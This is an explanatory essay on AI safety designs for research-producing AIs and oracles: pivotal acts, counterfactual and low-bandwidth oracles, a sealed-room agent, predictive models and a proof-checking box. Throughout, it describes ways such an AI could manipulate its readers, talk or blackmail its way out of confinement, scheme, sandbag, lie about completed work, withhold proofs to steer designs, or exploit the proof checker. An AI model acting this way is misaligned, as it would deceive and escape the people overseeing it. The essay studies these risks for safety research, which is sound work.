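# Research output as an AI's channel to the world: oracles, automated researchers and the people who read them

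## Acting directly and acting through readers

An AI can change the world directly, for instance by operating machines, moving money or running software. It can also change the world indirectly, by producing research, such as papers, proofs, code and proposals, which people read and act on. Writers on AI safety have proposed both approaches as plans for the first AI system powerful enough to alter the course of history. In one plan, the system carries out a single decisive operation for its builders. In the other, it works as a researcher, and its findings have no effect until someone uses them.

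The research plan resembles an older idea, the oracle, which is an AI that affects the world only through its answers to questions. Both depend on controlling the output channel, which is everything that can pass from the AI to people or machines outside it. A confined-output design limits what may pass through that channel, or removes the AI's reason to use it to influence people. A very strict design would let out only mathematical proofs written in a formal language, with every step checked by software called a proof assistant, such as Lean. This approach is attractive because a person can look at the output before anything happens, but much depends on whether that person can tell sound research from research that is convincing and subtly wrong.

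### The pivotal act

The plan of direct action goes by the name of the pivotal act, a term that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The definition in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Since late 2021 researchers have used the term for good events that either settle the outcome or drastically raise the chance of a good one. Most of the argument concerns something narrower: a single large action, taken with the first aligned powerful AI, meant to prevent anyone from later causing catastrophe with AI. (An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its builders intend.)

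Arbital's definition of "pivotal" is deliberately narrow so that people cannot stretch it to cover whatever they are working on. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis both fall outside it, because other groups would go on building more powerful AI just as before. The entry compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones fatal. A card that turned the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

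Yudkowsky usually illustrates a pivotal act with an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and releases them into the open air to melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He chose this example because it is roughly as powerful as a real pivotal act would have to be, perhaps slightly more so. He does not recommend it, and he expects that some other act would be easier to carry out safely.

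Yudkowsky expects that, once AI can reach dangerous levels, only a few actors will have it for somewhere between three months and two years. Those few could agree not to push their systems too far. But the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading, so weaker and less careful actors would get it later, and one of them would build the system that kills everyone. Since restraint by the leaders would only delay this, he thinks somebody has to use the early AI to change the situation before the others catch up. On his view, people can't do this without AI, or they could do it today.

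The argument assumes that the window is short and that a single failure would be fatal. Anyone who expects slower diffusion or effective international controls has much less reason to want a single decisive act. In *pivotal acts means something specific*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant objects to the concept itself, arguing that the term puts an artificial break in a continuous range of actions and that heroic interventions are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. Arbital's own card game lends this objection some support. It classifies improvements of one and eighty percentage points but gives little guidance on the large range between them, where much useful research would probably fall.

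### From output to effect

An automated researcher is an AI that does research and produces papers, code, proofs or proposals. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested to Yudkowsky that automated research could be the pivotal act if the AI made progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was a worse choice than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts looks much easier to build safely than an aligned superintelligence, and would help greatly with building one.

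An AI that acts only through readers affects the world in five steps: the AI produces an output, someone selects it, a reader evaluates it, an institution adopts it, and people or machines act on it. The reader is whoever evaluates the output and decides whether others should use it. To adopt an output is to decide to act on it, by building on it, running it or changing a policy because of it.

Suppose a laboratory asks a group of AI agents to find a training method that stops its next chatbot from telling users whatever they would like to hear. The agents test many variants and write up those that lower the flattery score. They also have to decide what counts as flattery, which conversations to test and how to present a mixed result, even though the task looks well defined. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the same observation about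 automated red teaming, in which AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The agents decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and those small decisions affect whether the whole experiment is valid.

Suppose the agents return two hundred write-ups. Nobody at the laboratory will read them all, so an engineer sorts them by score or asks another AI to pick the best ten. Sorting by score favours any method that exploits a weakness in the test. As Bowkis and colleagues describe, letting an AI choose gives readers less to check, but they must trust its judgement about which papers matter.

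A researcher then evaluates one of the ten by reading the report, looking through the code and perhaps rerunning the experiment. How much she learns depends on what the experiment measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which AI systems developed methods against ten known faults in how models behave. The results rest on public benchmarks and automated auditing tools, which are only proxies for behaviour in deployment. The experimenters checked for lost ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so a method could have damaged something else without their noticing. They also did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks, which is a serious gap for a laboratory that plans such training. A careful reader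 could confirm every number in such a report and still not know whether the method would work in her own chatbot.

Her approval has no effect until the laboratory uses the method to train its next model. Other people may make that decision, with a release date to meet and a one-page summary of her review. If the laboratory publishes the method, competitors can adopt it too, with less evidence than she had.

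Finally, computers carry out the training run, and the finished chatbot is released to users. If the research concerns AI safety, it can also affect the AI systems that do later research. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, once there is good enough evidence that a new model is safe, it joins the workforce that studies its successor. A fault in the training method could then affect the system that helps to write the next round of papers.

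The table sets this route beside the pivotal act in its direct form.

| | Pivotal act | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The AI, or its operators by means of it | The people and institutions that adopt the work, and the machines they run |
| Human decisions before the effect | One, to authorise the act; possibly none after that | Several: selection, evaluation, adoption, usually deployment as well |
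| Speed | Fast, since it must finish before rivals catch up | As slow as reading, testing and approval |
| Reversibility | Poor; a lasting change is the purpose | Good before adoption; afterwards it depends on whether anyone notices the fault in time |
| What people must trust | The AI's aims and its plan, on the first attempt | The readers' ability to find faults, and the AI wherever they cannot check |

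The slowness of the research route is a problem. If Yudkowsky is right about the window, the reading, testing and committee meetings must also fit inside it. Carlsmith has a related worry that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that AI that speeds up AI development could leave them behind. He considers an arrangement in which the automated work continues while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only if they identify a problem. This removes the delay, but it also means that the work goes ahead unless a reader objects, instead of waiting until a reader approves. In the extreme case, which Carlsmith calls "hand-off", people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research.

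The effects of research are also harder to reverse than they look. In most sciences a wrong result does limited harm, because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks this protection where it matters most, because a laboratory may conclude from a flawed body of research that a dangerous model is safe, and deploy it before anyone finds the flaw.

### A difference of degree

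The two plans overlap. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes an AI that designs nanotechnology as well as one that deploys it, provided the design gives the operators a direct route to something decisive, such as preventing hostile superintelligences. Such an act would begin as a document that somebody hands to a laboratory. Yudkowsky has argued that this human step makes no obvious difference to safety. A firm that synthesises proteins would return the same molecules whether an AI sent it the DNA sequences directly or a person read them off a screen and typed them into an email.

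He seems right about that case, because the person at the keyboard cannot tell what the sequences will do and so could not have found a reason to refuse. The number of people between the AI and the effect is therefore a poor measure of safety. A better measure would be the number who understood enough to say no, and on that measure a research programme with four levels of approval might score no higher than the email.

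A persuasive paper, however, is itself an intervention. A report that convinced every major laboratory to drop a particular safety test would change which systems they release, even if its author did nothing but write it. Automated researchers also do more than write. The agents in the chatbot example ran experiments on real computers, so they had some effect on the world before any person made a selection.

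Confining an AI to research may still make it safer. Ngo argues that systems trained mainly to answer questions and understand the world may never acquire the traits needed to pursue goals in it, because they would have little use for those traits in training. Yudkowsky expects the ability to solve hard problems and the ability to pursue goals to develop together, because solving hard problems already involves searching for steps that lead to a chosen result. He allows that an AI that only planned for hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. They disagree about how much the restriction helps, which depends on what training produces inside the system, and a label such as "research only" does not settle that.

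### Error and influence

Research output can mislead its readers through undetected error, in which the AI makes an honest mistake, the reader misses it, and the institution adopts it along with the rest of the output. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a research agent builds a test to catch a deceptive model and saves it as scheming_test.py, a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

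Output can also mislead because the AI shaped it to influence its readers. The main worry is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Some writers use the word more narrowly, for an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. A scheming automated researcher might sabotage a safety study, or write a proposal whose real purpose is to get itself more computing power.

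Some cases fall near the border between honest error and scheming. When developers train an AI on human approval, they reward work that looks right to the judges. Mistakes that judges can see become rarer, and those that remain are disproportionately ones that judges miss. A paper from such a system may get past reviewers as if it were designed to, although nobody designed it that way and the AI need not have a hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as error. False reports of success are harder to classify. According to OpenAI figures that they cite, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples. That is hardly an honest error, but it need not be scheming either, because their definition of scheming allows isolated misbehaviour of this type to fall outside it.

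Honest errors and deliberate falsehoods need different remedies. A second reviewer with a different background, or another group repeating the work, has a fair chance of catching an honest error, because the error wasn't designed to get past them. A scheming AI could choose its falsehoods with the checks in mind, and Carlsmith concludes that reviewers facing that possibility need higher standards of evaluation. He adds that such an AI might also sandbag, withholding good research that it was capable of doing. Better reviewing would not fix this, because the reviewers would have no work to find fault with.

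## An AI that only answers questions: the Oxford proposal and its safer versions

Careful reviewing is one defence against an AI that shapes its output to influence people. Another is to build the AI so that it gains nothing by influencing them. Researchers have pursued this idea mainly through oracles, AIs that only answer questions.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined such question-answering systems, or oracles, at length in *Thinking inside the box* (*Minds and Machines*, 2012). They saw no strong reason to think AI would stop at human-level intelligence, and they worried that a superintelligent system could steer the future by goals its builders had got wrong. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, but an oracle might let people use a superintelligent system before anyone had solved it.

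The safeguards they considered include confining the machine physically, limiting the questions people ask it and shaping its motives. Physical confinement could mean a computer in a guarded room, with no network connection and a single channel for answers. This can stop an AI from copying itself onto other machines, but its answers still have to reach people, since they are the reason for building the oracle. A sufficiently skilled oracle might win its keepers' trust by pretending to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail them, or give answers whose effects lead to its release much later. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out. The person playing the oracle succeeded surprisingly often. Informal games between people are weak evidence about AI, but researchers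 have since measured how well real systems persuade human judges.

Limiting the questions has a different weakness, because a question that seems harmless can still get a dangerous answer. If someone asks for a cheaper way to make a common drug, the oracle could describe a process with a harmful by-product that nobody thought to test for. The people who decide which questions to forbid have to foresee such answers from a system more intelligent than they are, and each restriction makes the oracle less useful.

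Shaping the oracle's motives, for example by rewarding it only for true answers, would address the cause of the danger. But a system rewarded for being right may also benefit from having more computing power or a more predictable world. And builders who could give an AI exactly the motives they intended would have little need for an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

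Even if an oracle is perfectly safe, confining it does not make the systems that other people build any safer. A rival whose AI acts without waiting for a human reader may also gain a commercial or military advantage, which would pressure the oracle's owners to loosen its restrictions. The oracle could still help by working out how to build AI safely, but only if the people building other systems read and adopt its answers.

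### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can change events without escaping, because people act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with imaginary companies whose investors and customers hear the oracle's profit forecasts. Each company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60 percent of the forecast figure.

Suppose a company would have earned 6. If the oracle announces 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the forecast is wrong because people listened to it. An oracle trained to be right after the announcement would look for a figure that is still correct once everyone has heard it, which here is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast is accurate, and announcing it has raised the company's profit by three quarters.

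Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if the oracle gave them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle answers 0.1, the investors stop funding her and 0.1 is correct. If it answers 0.9, everyone works harder and 0.9 is correct. An answer of 0.8 would also be correct, but less stable. By picking one of these numbers, the oracle makes a decision about her company, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

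Accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast the oracle should give. A common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A self-fulfilling forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A self-fulfilling forecast of 0.1 has the same expected penalty, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the founder's success to her failure. If the lower forecast were 0.05 instead, its expected penalty would be 0.0475, and the oracle would score better by giving the forecast that makes her likely to fail.

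Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, expect this pull towards predictable outcomes to be dangerous in general, because highly predictable worlds are seldom good. They note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. If people refuse to act on a forecast of disaster, the oracle does best by finding a predictable future that looks good to its readers, who are poor judges of complicated situations far ahead. People will also sometimes bring about a bad outcome knowingly. For example, an investor who hears that a share will fall is better off selling, even if everyone would prefer that it rose.

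Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) treats a forecast as honest if it stays true once announced, and develops scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that can bring the forecaster as close to honesty as desired. But the founder's oracle could still choose among three answers that are all honest in this sense.

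Much research doesn't have this problem. A theorem or a claim about the shape of a protein is true or false no matter who reads it. But a paper predicting that one approach to AI safety will outperform the others could attract enough money and talent to that approach to make the prediction come true.

### Reward for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive by paying only for answers that nobody reads. Someone asks about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle answers. A random draw then decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer. Once in a while an erasure event occurs. In that case nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the one against the other. The rule is:

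reward = I(E) × S(answer, outcome)

Here E is the erasure event, I(E) is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a score for accuracy. S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The squared penalty is proper when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. For an event with a 70 percent chance of happening, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1.

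Swaying a reader earns the oracle nothing. Suppose an erasure happens once in a hundred questions and scores run from 0 to 1. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.9, while a message that would persuade any reader to connect the oracle to the internet would score only 0.2 as a forecast. The honest answer has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the manipulative one 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. In the ninety-nine cases without an erasure, the manipulative message would persuade its readers but earn nothing, because the operators set the reward to zero before reading it. When an erasure happens, nobody reads the message, so its reward depends only on its score as a forecast.

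The oracle also gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast, because an unread answer can't change the outcome used to score it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the argument as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where no one reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one.

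Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small scale, training a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies of the kind described above. Its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on the answers people read, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecasts. For example, it would forecast 6 for the company that then earned 7.8. Because the network learned only from erased answers, a thousand training examples would require about 100,000 questions at a rate of one erasure per hundred.

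The safety argument holds only if the oracle cannot influence the random draw or the automatic scoring. The operators must also resist asking another oracle the same question after an erasure. If the oracle expects them to ask, its best forecast takes account of how people will react to the other oracle's answer, which brings back the influence the design was meant to remove.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. It describes what would happen if nobody read it, but the founder does read it, and she knew she would when she asked. The objection seems right for her question but matters much less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. An engineer who asks which valve in a chemical plant is most likely to fail wants to know what will happen if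 nobody intervenes, so that she can prevent the failure.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range of values, fixed by a mathematical rule so that the oracle has nothing to choose. The rule selects the smallest set of values that will still contain the actual outcome however readers narrow it down. For the company above, the range would run from 6 to 10.5 if people react to a range much as they would to some figure within it. The lower end is the profit if the oracle reports nothing. The upper end is the limit reached by announcing 6, then the resulting 7.8, then the resulting 8.88, and so on. An investor may find this range too wide to be useful, and the rule requires an oracle that can estimate how people would react to each possible answer. Heitzig offers the rule to the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build predictors without goals.

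### Scoring an unread paper

The counterfactual oracle suits forecasts much better than research. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a question about whether a medical treatment works will get a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the automatic system scores the erased ones.

A research paper has no single outcome to wait for. It may contain dozens of claims, and much of its value lies in the choice of problem and the quality of the explanation. If an oracle writes a paper proposing a new way to detect deception in AI systems and an erasure occurs, the automatic system has to give the paper a numerical score.

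The system scoring the unread paper can't ask a scientist to grade it, because she would then be a reader, and the oracle would gain by persuading her. An AI grader has the same weakness if some papers can exploit its faults. A robotic laboratory or a computer cluster could repeat the paper's experiments and catch invented results, but a badly designed test for deception can produce the same misleading number twice. The system could also wait several years to see whether the method caught any deceptive models, but somebody would have to read the paper to use the method. Otherwise, a machine would have to carry out the paper's proposal without human inspection, and the oracle would then be acting on the world directly.

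Formal proofs are the easiest case, because a proof assistant can score them and nothing in the text can manipulate it. For most other research, the counterfactual oracle needs a judge that can recognise good work and can't be manipulated. Anyone with such a judge could also use it on ordinary papers.

### Ten bits at a time

The low-bandwidth oracle, also from Armstrong and O'Rourke, lets people read every answer but limits how much an answer can contain. The operators list the answers that they consider safe, and the oracle picks one. In the strictest version it can only pick yes or no. The information in such a choice is usually measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so one choice among 1,000 carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

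A paper carries far more information than one choice from the list. If, given the text so far, the author has the equivalent of eight equally likely options for each word, then each word carries 3 bits and a paper of 10,000 words carries 30,000, as much as 3,000 choices from the list. With a hundred options per word, the paper would carry about 66,000 bits. The exact figure depends on how predictable the prose is, but it is in the tens of thousands.

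The difference matters because the design's safety comes from having someone read the permitted answers in advance and strike out any that look dangerous. A careful person can do this for 1,000 answers but not for every possible paper, since the number of possible 30,000-bit papers is about 9,000 digits long.

Assembling a paper from many small oracle answers can be dangerous if the answers can't be judged separately. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe operators who trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only judge the two halves together, the oracles may cooperate, each supplying half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that cares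 about its total reward over many questions poses the same risk. In research, individual pieces are often hard to judge separately. The opening lemma of a proof may be checkable, but a paragraph about experimental design may look reasonable until a reader sees how a later paragraph uses it.

The low-bandwidth oracle fits research better if people do the writing and the oracle only chooses. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving it a list of research projects and asking which is most likely to succeed. The sponsor then funds the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. That judgement can be entirely subjective. But each comparison would take years, and knowing which project the oracle recommended could sway the judges, so it would be better not to tell them.

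Self-fulfilling answers are a problem here too, since people read what the oracle picks. Suppose one share would otherwise rise by 5 percent and another by 4, and the oracle's recommendation adds 3 percentage points to whichever it names. If it names the first, the gains are 8 and 4 percent, and if it names the second, they are 5 and 7. Either way, the share it names gains more, so its answer proves correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

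The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of its importance. If a laboratory asked whether its next model was safe to release, the one-bit answer could be the oracle's most consequential output. An answer that short leaves little room for persuasion, but it also gives the reader no argument to check.

### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a boxed myopic agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator reads it, types replies and gives the agent rewards between 0 and 1. The agent is called myopic because it chooses its actions to maximise reward within the current session only.

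If the operator presses the button to open the door, the session ends before the door unlocks, and the agent receives zero reward for the remaining time. Information can't leave the room in any other way. By the time the agent's words can affect anything outside, all its rewards for the session are fixed. Even a plan that was certain to gain money or power outside the room would therefore be useless to it.

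The agent has to learn this about its situation, but it could instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory. It might then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that ends with someone tampering with that memory. This belief and the correct one both fit everything the agent has observed, provided that nobody has tampered with the memory before. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a favourable diagram of causes and incentives doesn't guarantee favourable behaviour, and the warning applies equally to the counterfactual oracle. The AI acts on what it believes its reward depends on, which may differ from what the diagram shows.

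They favour the harmless belief by penalising explanations of the world that need a lot of memory during a session. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than keeping track of the room alone, so a strong enough penalty should eventually eliminate beliefs in which outside events affect the reward. Their proof assumes this difference in memory. They support the assumption with what they call a proof of concept, a comparison of learning programs on a public leaderboard in which the better programs used more memory in larger environments. Their result also holds only in the limit, after enough sessions, and the algorithm requires far too much computation to run. They present the work as a theoretical step towards practical designs.

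Under those assumptions, the agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do much better, and they imagine it proposing groundbreaking cancer research from data the operator supplies. No program can recognise a promising research agenda, so the operator has to assign the reward for one. Cohen and colleagues say the operator is included to widen the range of tasks, not as a safety measure.

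The persuasive paper is a problem here too because, as they acknowledge, the agent has an incentive to give convincing solutions, which will be correct only as far as the operator is good at recognising correctness. The sealed room removes the agent's reason to influence the world, but not its reason to influence its reader. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to influence a reader, but it can't benefit from a reader's judgement either. The operator in the sealed room must also decide on the reward before leaving, so nothing that happens outside can count towards it. She can check a calculation or run a program on the computer beside her, but she can't wait for a clinical trial or ask another laboratory to repeat an experiment.

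Cohen and colleagues do not regard this sort of deception as dangerous, because people can learn from it. When a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, a team of operators begins its next session knowing more about the problem. The operators hear a new proposal in one session and ask for the best argument against it in the next, and each round makes them better judges. This is reasonable if a faulty paper does little harm before someone finds the fault, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds for alignment research.

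The room would still be a real improvement if it worked. Any faults in this agent's papers would be there because the operator liked the papers that way, not because the agent wanted to cause something outside the room. Later reviewers would be looking for mistakes that one reader had missed, rather than a plan designed to get past every reader.

Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens some disaster outside unless the operator rewards it. They think such a threat would lack credibility because the agent can only affect the outside world through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. That defense wouldn't help an operator who leaves with a research proposal she believes in, since she came to get research she could act on.

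### Predicting what people would have written

A laboratory could also score an unread paper against one written by human researchers. After an erasure, it could give its own staff the question and a year to work on it, then compare the oracle's text with theirs. If one question in a hundred led to an erasure, the staff would have to do that project themselves, and for the other ninety-nine they would get predictions of their own future work. The predictions would tend to contain human mistakes, which human reviewers know how to look for.

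Hubinger and colleagues develop a version of this idea for language models. Because these models learn by predicting text, the researchers propose giving one the beginning of a document and having it predict what would probably follow. The user has to choose a beginning that makes good research likely. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, as an article with that title probably would have in 2023. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an organisation that researches alignment, the output promised a full solution but described it only in general terms. They point out that the prompt had elicited a document that claims to solve the problem, and that nothing showed this was the model's best attempt.

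The main danger they see is that the model may predict the wrong author. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by an exceptional human in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Similarly, as AI gets better at research, a model becomes more likely to attribute excellent research to an AI. GPT-3.5 did something similar when it ended one of its own articles on the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. A model that predicts the work of a hostile superintelligence could produce harmful text even if the model has no goals and is much less intelligent than the author it is predicting.

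Suppose, for example, that a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving alignment within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence already existing and publishing a false solution to manipulate its readers. If someone asks the model for a solution dated next year, the superintelligence is ten times as likely as people to be the author, so the model should predict the false solution about 91 percent of the time. If someone asks instead for a modest result that people had a 1 in 10 chance of reaching, the superintelligence's share falls to about 1 percent, even if it would fake the modest result just as readily.

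Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep the predicted author human. Researchers could ask the model for research from an imagined world in which a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories, so that nobody there can build powerful AI. But if the model predicts that a hostile AI may already exist, it may also predict that this AI faked the reports of the disaster. Researchers could instead train the model only on text from before AI became capable, but this would exclude much useful data. Or they could split the research into many short projects and have the model predict each separately. The results of one project can't serve as the starting point for the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is a sign of AI at work. And if each prediction has an independent 1 percent chance of imitating a hostile author, a programme of a hundred predictions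 will contain one such imitation on average.

Hubinger and colleagues also try to combine prediction with the counterfactual oracle. People would commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, then ask the model to predict a world where that result came up. This should stop the model from considering its own influence. But other AI systems in that world may be predicting what the model would have written, and people may read those predictions, so what the model would have written can still influence the world indirectly. They conclude that people probably have to ask the model to predict a world with no powerful AI at all.

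All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was plausible for models trained only on text, because prediction is a simple goal. They were less sure about models further trained with human feedback, and developers now train research agents extensively with reinforcement learning.

If hostile AI systems are unlikely to exist in the future, asking a model to predict that future is fairly safe, but so is the world without its help. If they are likely to exist, the model may predict what one of them would write, which makes its predictions dangerous just when people most need help. Prediction therefore reduces the overall risk only if people can steer the model towards human authors. Even then, it can only provide work that a human society could produce. Hubinger and colleagues advise asking for no more than the model can deliver. This means making increasingly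 ambitious requests, measuring the quality of the results and stopping when it no longer improves, since a more ambitious request would only make the model more likely to predict what an AI would write.

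## An AI that may only output checked proofs, and whether that would be enough

A model that imitates human authors still produces text that can mislead the people who read it. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an entry by Yudkowsky and others, describes an AI whose writing no person sees. People choose a mathematical statement, the AI tries to prove it, and a machine checks the proof. The people learn only whether the machine accepted it.

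Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A formal proof in ZF is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A simple program can check the list line by line without understanding the theorem.

### Shrinking the channel

The entry is a dialogue between Alice, who keeps proposing safer ways to run an oracle, and Bob, who looks for flaws in each. Alice first puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the radio signal depends on currents inside the computer, which the AI might learn to influence. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers, and that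 keeping it ignorant of people may not help, because it could infer a lot from its own code. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits and delivers it at a fixed time, since a delay can also carry a message.

She would use those few bits to ask which of two policies offers the better way out of the danger from AI. Bob doesn't trust the answer. If the builders got the AI's goals wrong, it could name whichever policy makes a later hostile AI more likely, and the people asking would have no way to tell.

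In Alice's last proposal, the proof box, people choose the theorem, so the AI cannot raise a subject of its own. The proof goes to the checker and never to a reader, so the AI cannot influence anyone with a clever explanation or a hidden message. The checker prints 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, and then thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys it. Unlike a yes-or-no oracle, which can answer yes to anything, the AI cannot get a 1 by lying, because a sound checker prints 1 only if the theorem follows from the axioms. Bob agrees that the complete system might work.

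The AI can still withhold a proof. A 0 may mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. If people submit twenty provable theorems to an AI that can prove them all, it can produce any of 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of ones and zeros. None of these would make people believe a false theorem, but the pattern could influence which research they pursue next.

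Withholding matters more if people use the box to design something. In the comments under the entry, readers compare the box to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a string of zeros and ones satisfying a list of logical conditions. One commenter notes that people can extract a whole solution from yes-or-no answers by asking about one digit at a time. Suppose the only valid designs for a small circuit are 0110 and 1011. Engineers ask whether any valid design starts with 0, get a proof that one does, and continue until they have 0110, without the AI influencing the result. But if the AI withholds the first proof, the engineers conclude that every valid design starts with 1, and they end up with 1011. An AI that can decline to answer can therefore steer them to whichever valid design it prefers.

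The checker is also a possible weakness. A proof is an input file, and a skilled attacker can write a file that exploits a bug in the checker. Keeping the checker small makes such bugs easier to find, and destroying it after use limits what an attacker could do by exploiting one.

### Safe and useless

Alice suggests asking the box about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Bob accepts that the box could advance some branches of mathematics by decades, but he doesn't consider that pivotal.

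He also doesn't think the box would do much for research on AI safety. At his own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), when people knew exactly which theorem they wanted, they almost always knew whether it was true. He estimates that their field would be a week or a month ahead if they had had the box from the start, because most of their work went into thinking up the theorems.

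Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, for example about a tiling agent, an AI that builds successors with the same goals as itself. Bob worries that the theorem could be true while the design that comes with it contains a weakness nobody thought to exclude, such as a susceptibility to blackmail. To make the box useful, Alice has given the AI a rich output channel and many ways to influence how people build later systems.

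Bob's estimate comes from one institute that does an unusual kind of mathematics. Software engineers often know exactly what they want to prove, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory. A proof box that certified the world's important software would make it much harder for a hostile AI to break into computers. That would still not be pivotal by Arbital's standard, but calling it "useless" seems too strong.

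### A plan on the screen

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier proposed a much more open channel, with a human reader as the safeguard. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. The part reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* argues that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

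Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In general, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of the action and the alternatives. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. A tool isn't instructed to maximise anything through what it displays, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad plan first, but the user could examine its reasoning before acting.

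Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the summary is much harder to produce than it sounds. If a user asks a chess computer why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is the vast tree of positions it searched. If a planning program recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, the user can't work out herself that the protein will fold as predicted.

Requiring the plan to be understandable creates new problems, because the program must then choose an explanation by its predicted effect on the user. If its builders score it on the final outcome, it may do best by telling her something false that leads her to act in ways that raise its score. If they score it on whether her beliefs turn out true, it may do best with a self-fulfilling forecast.

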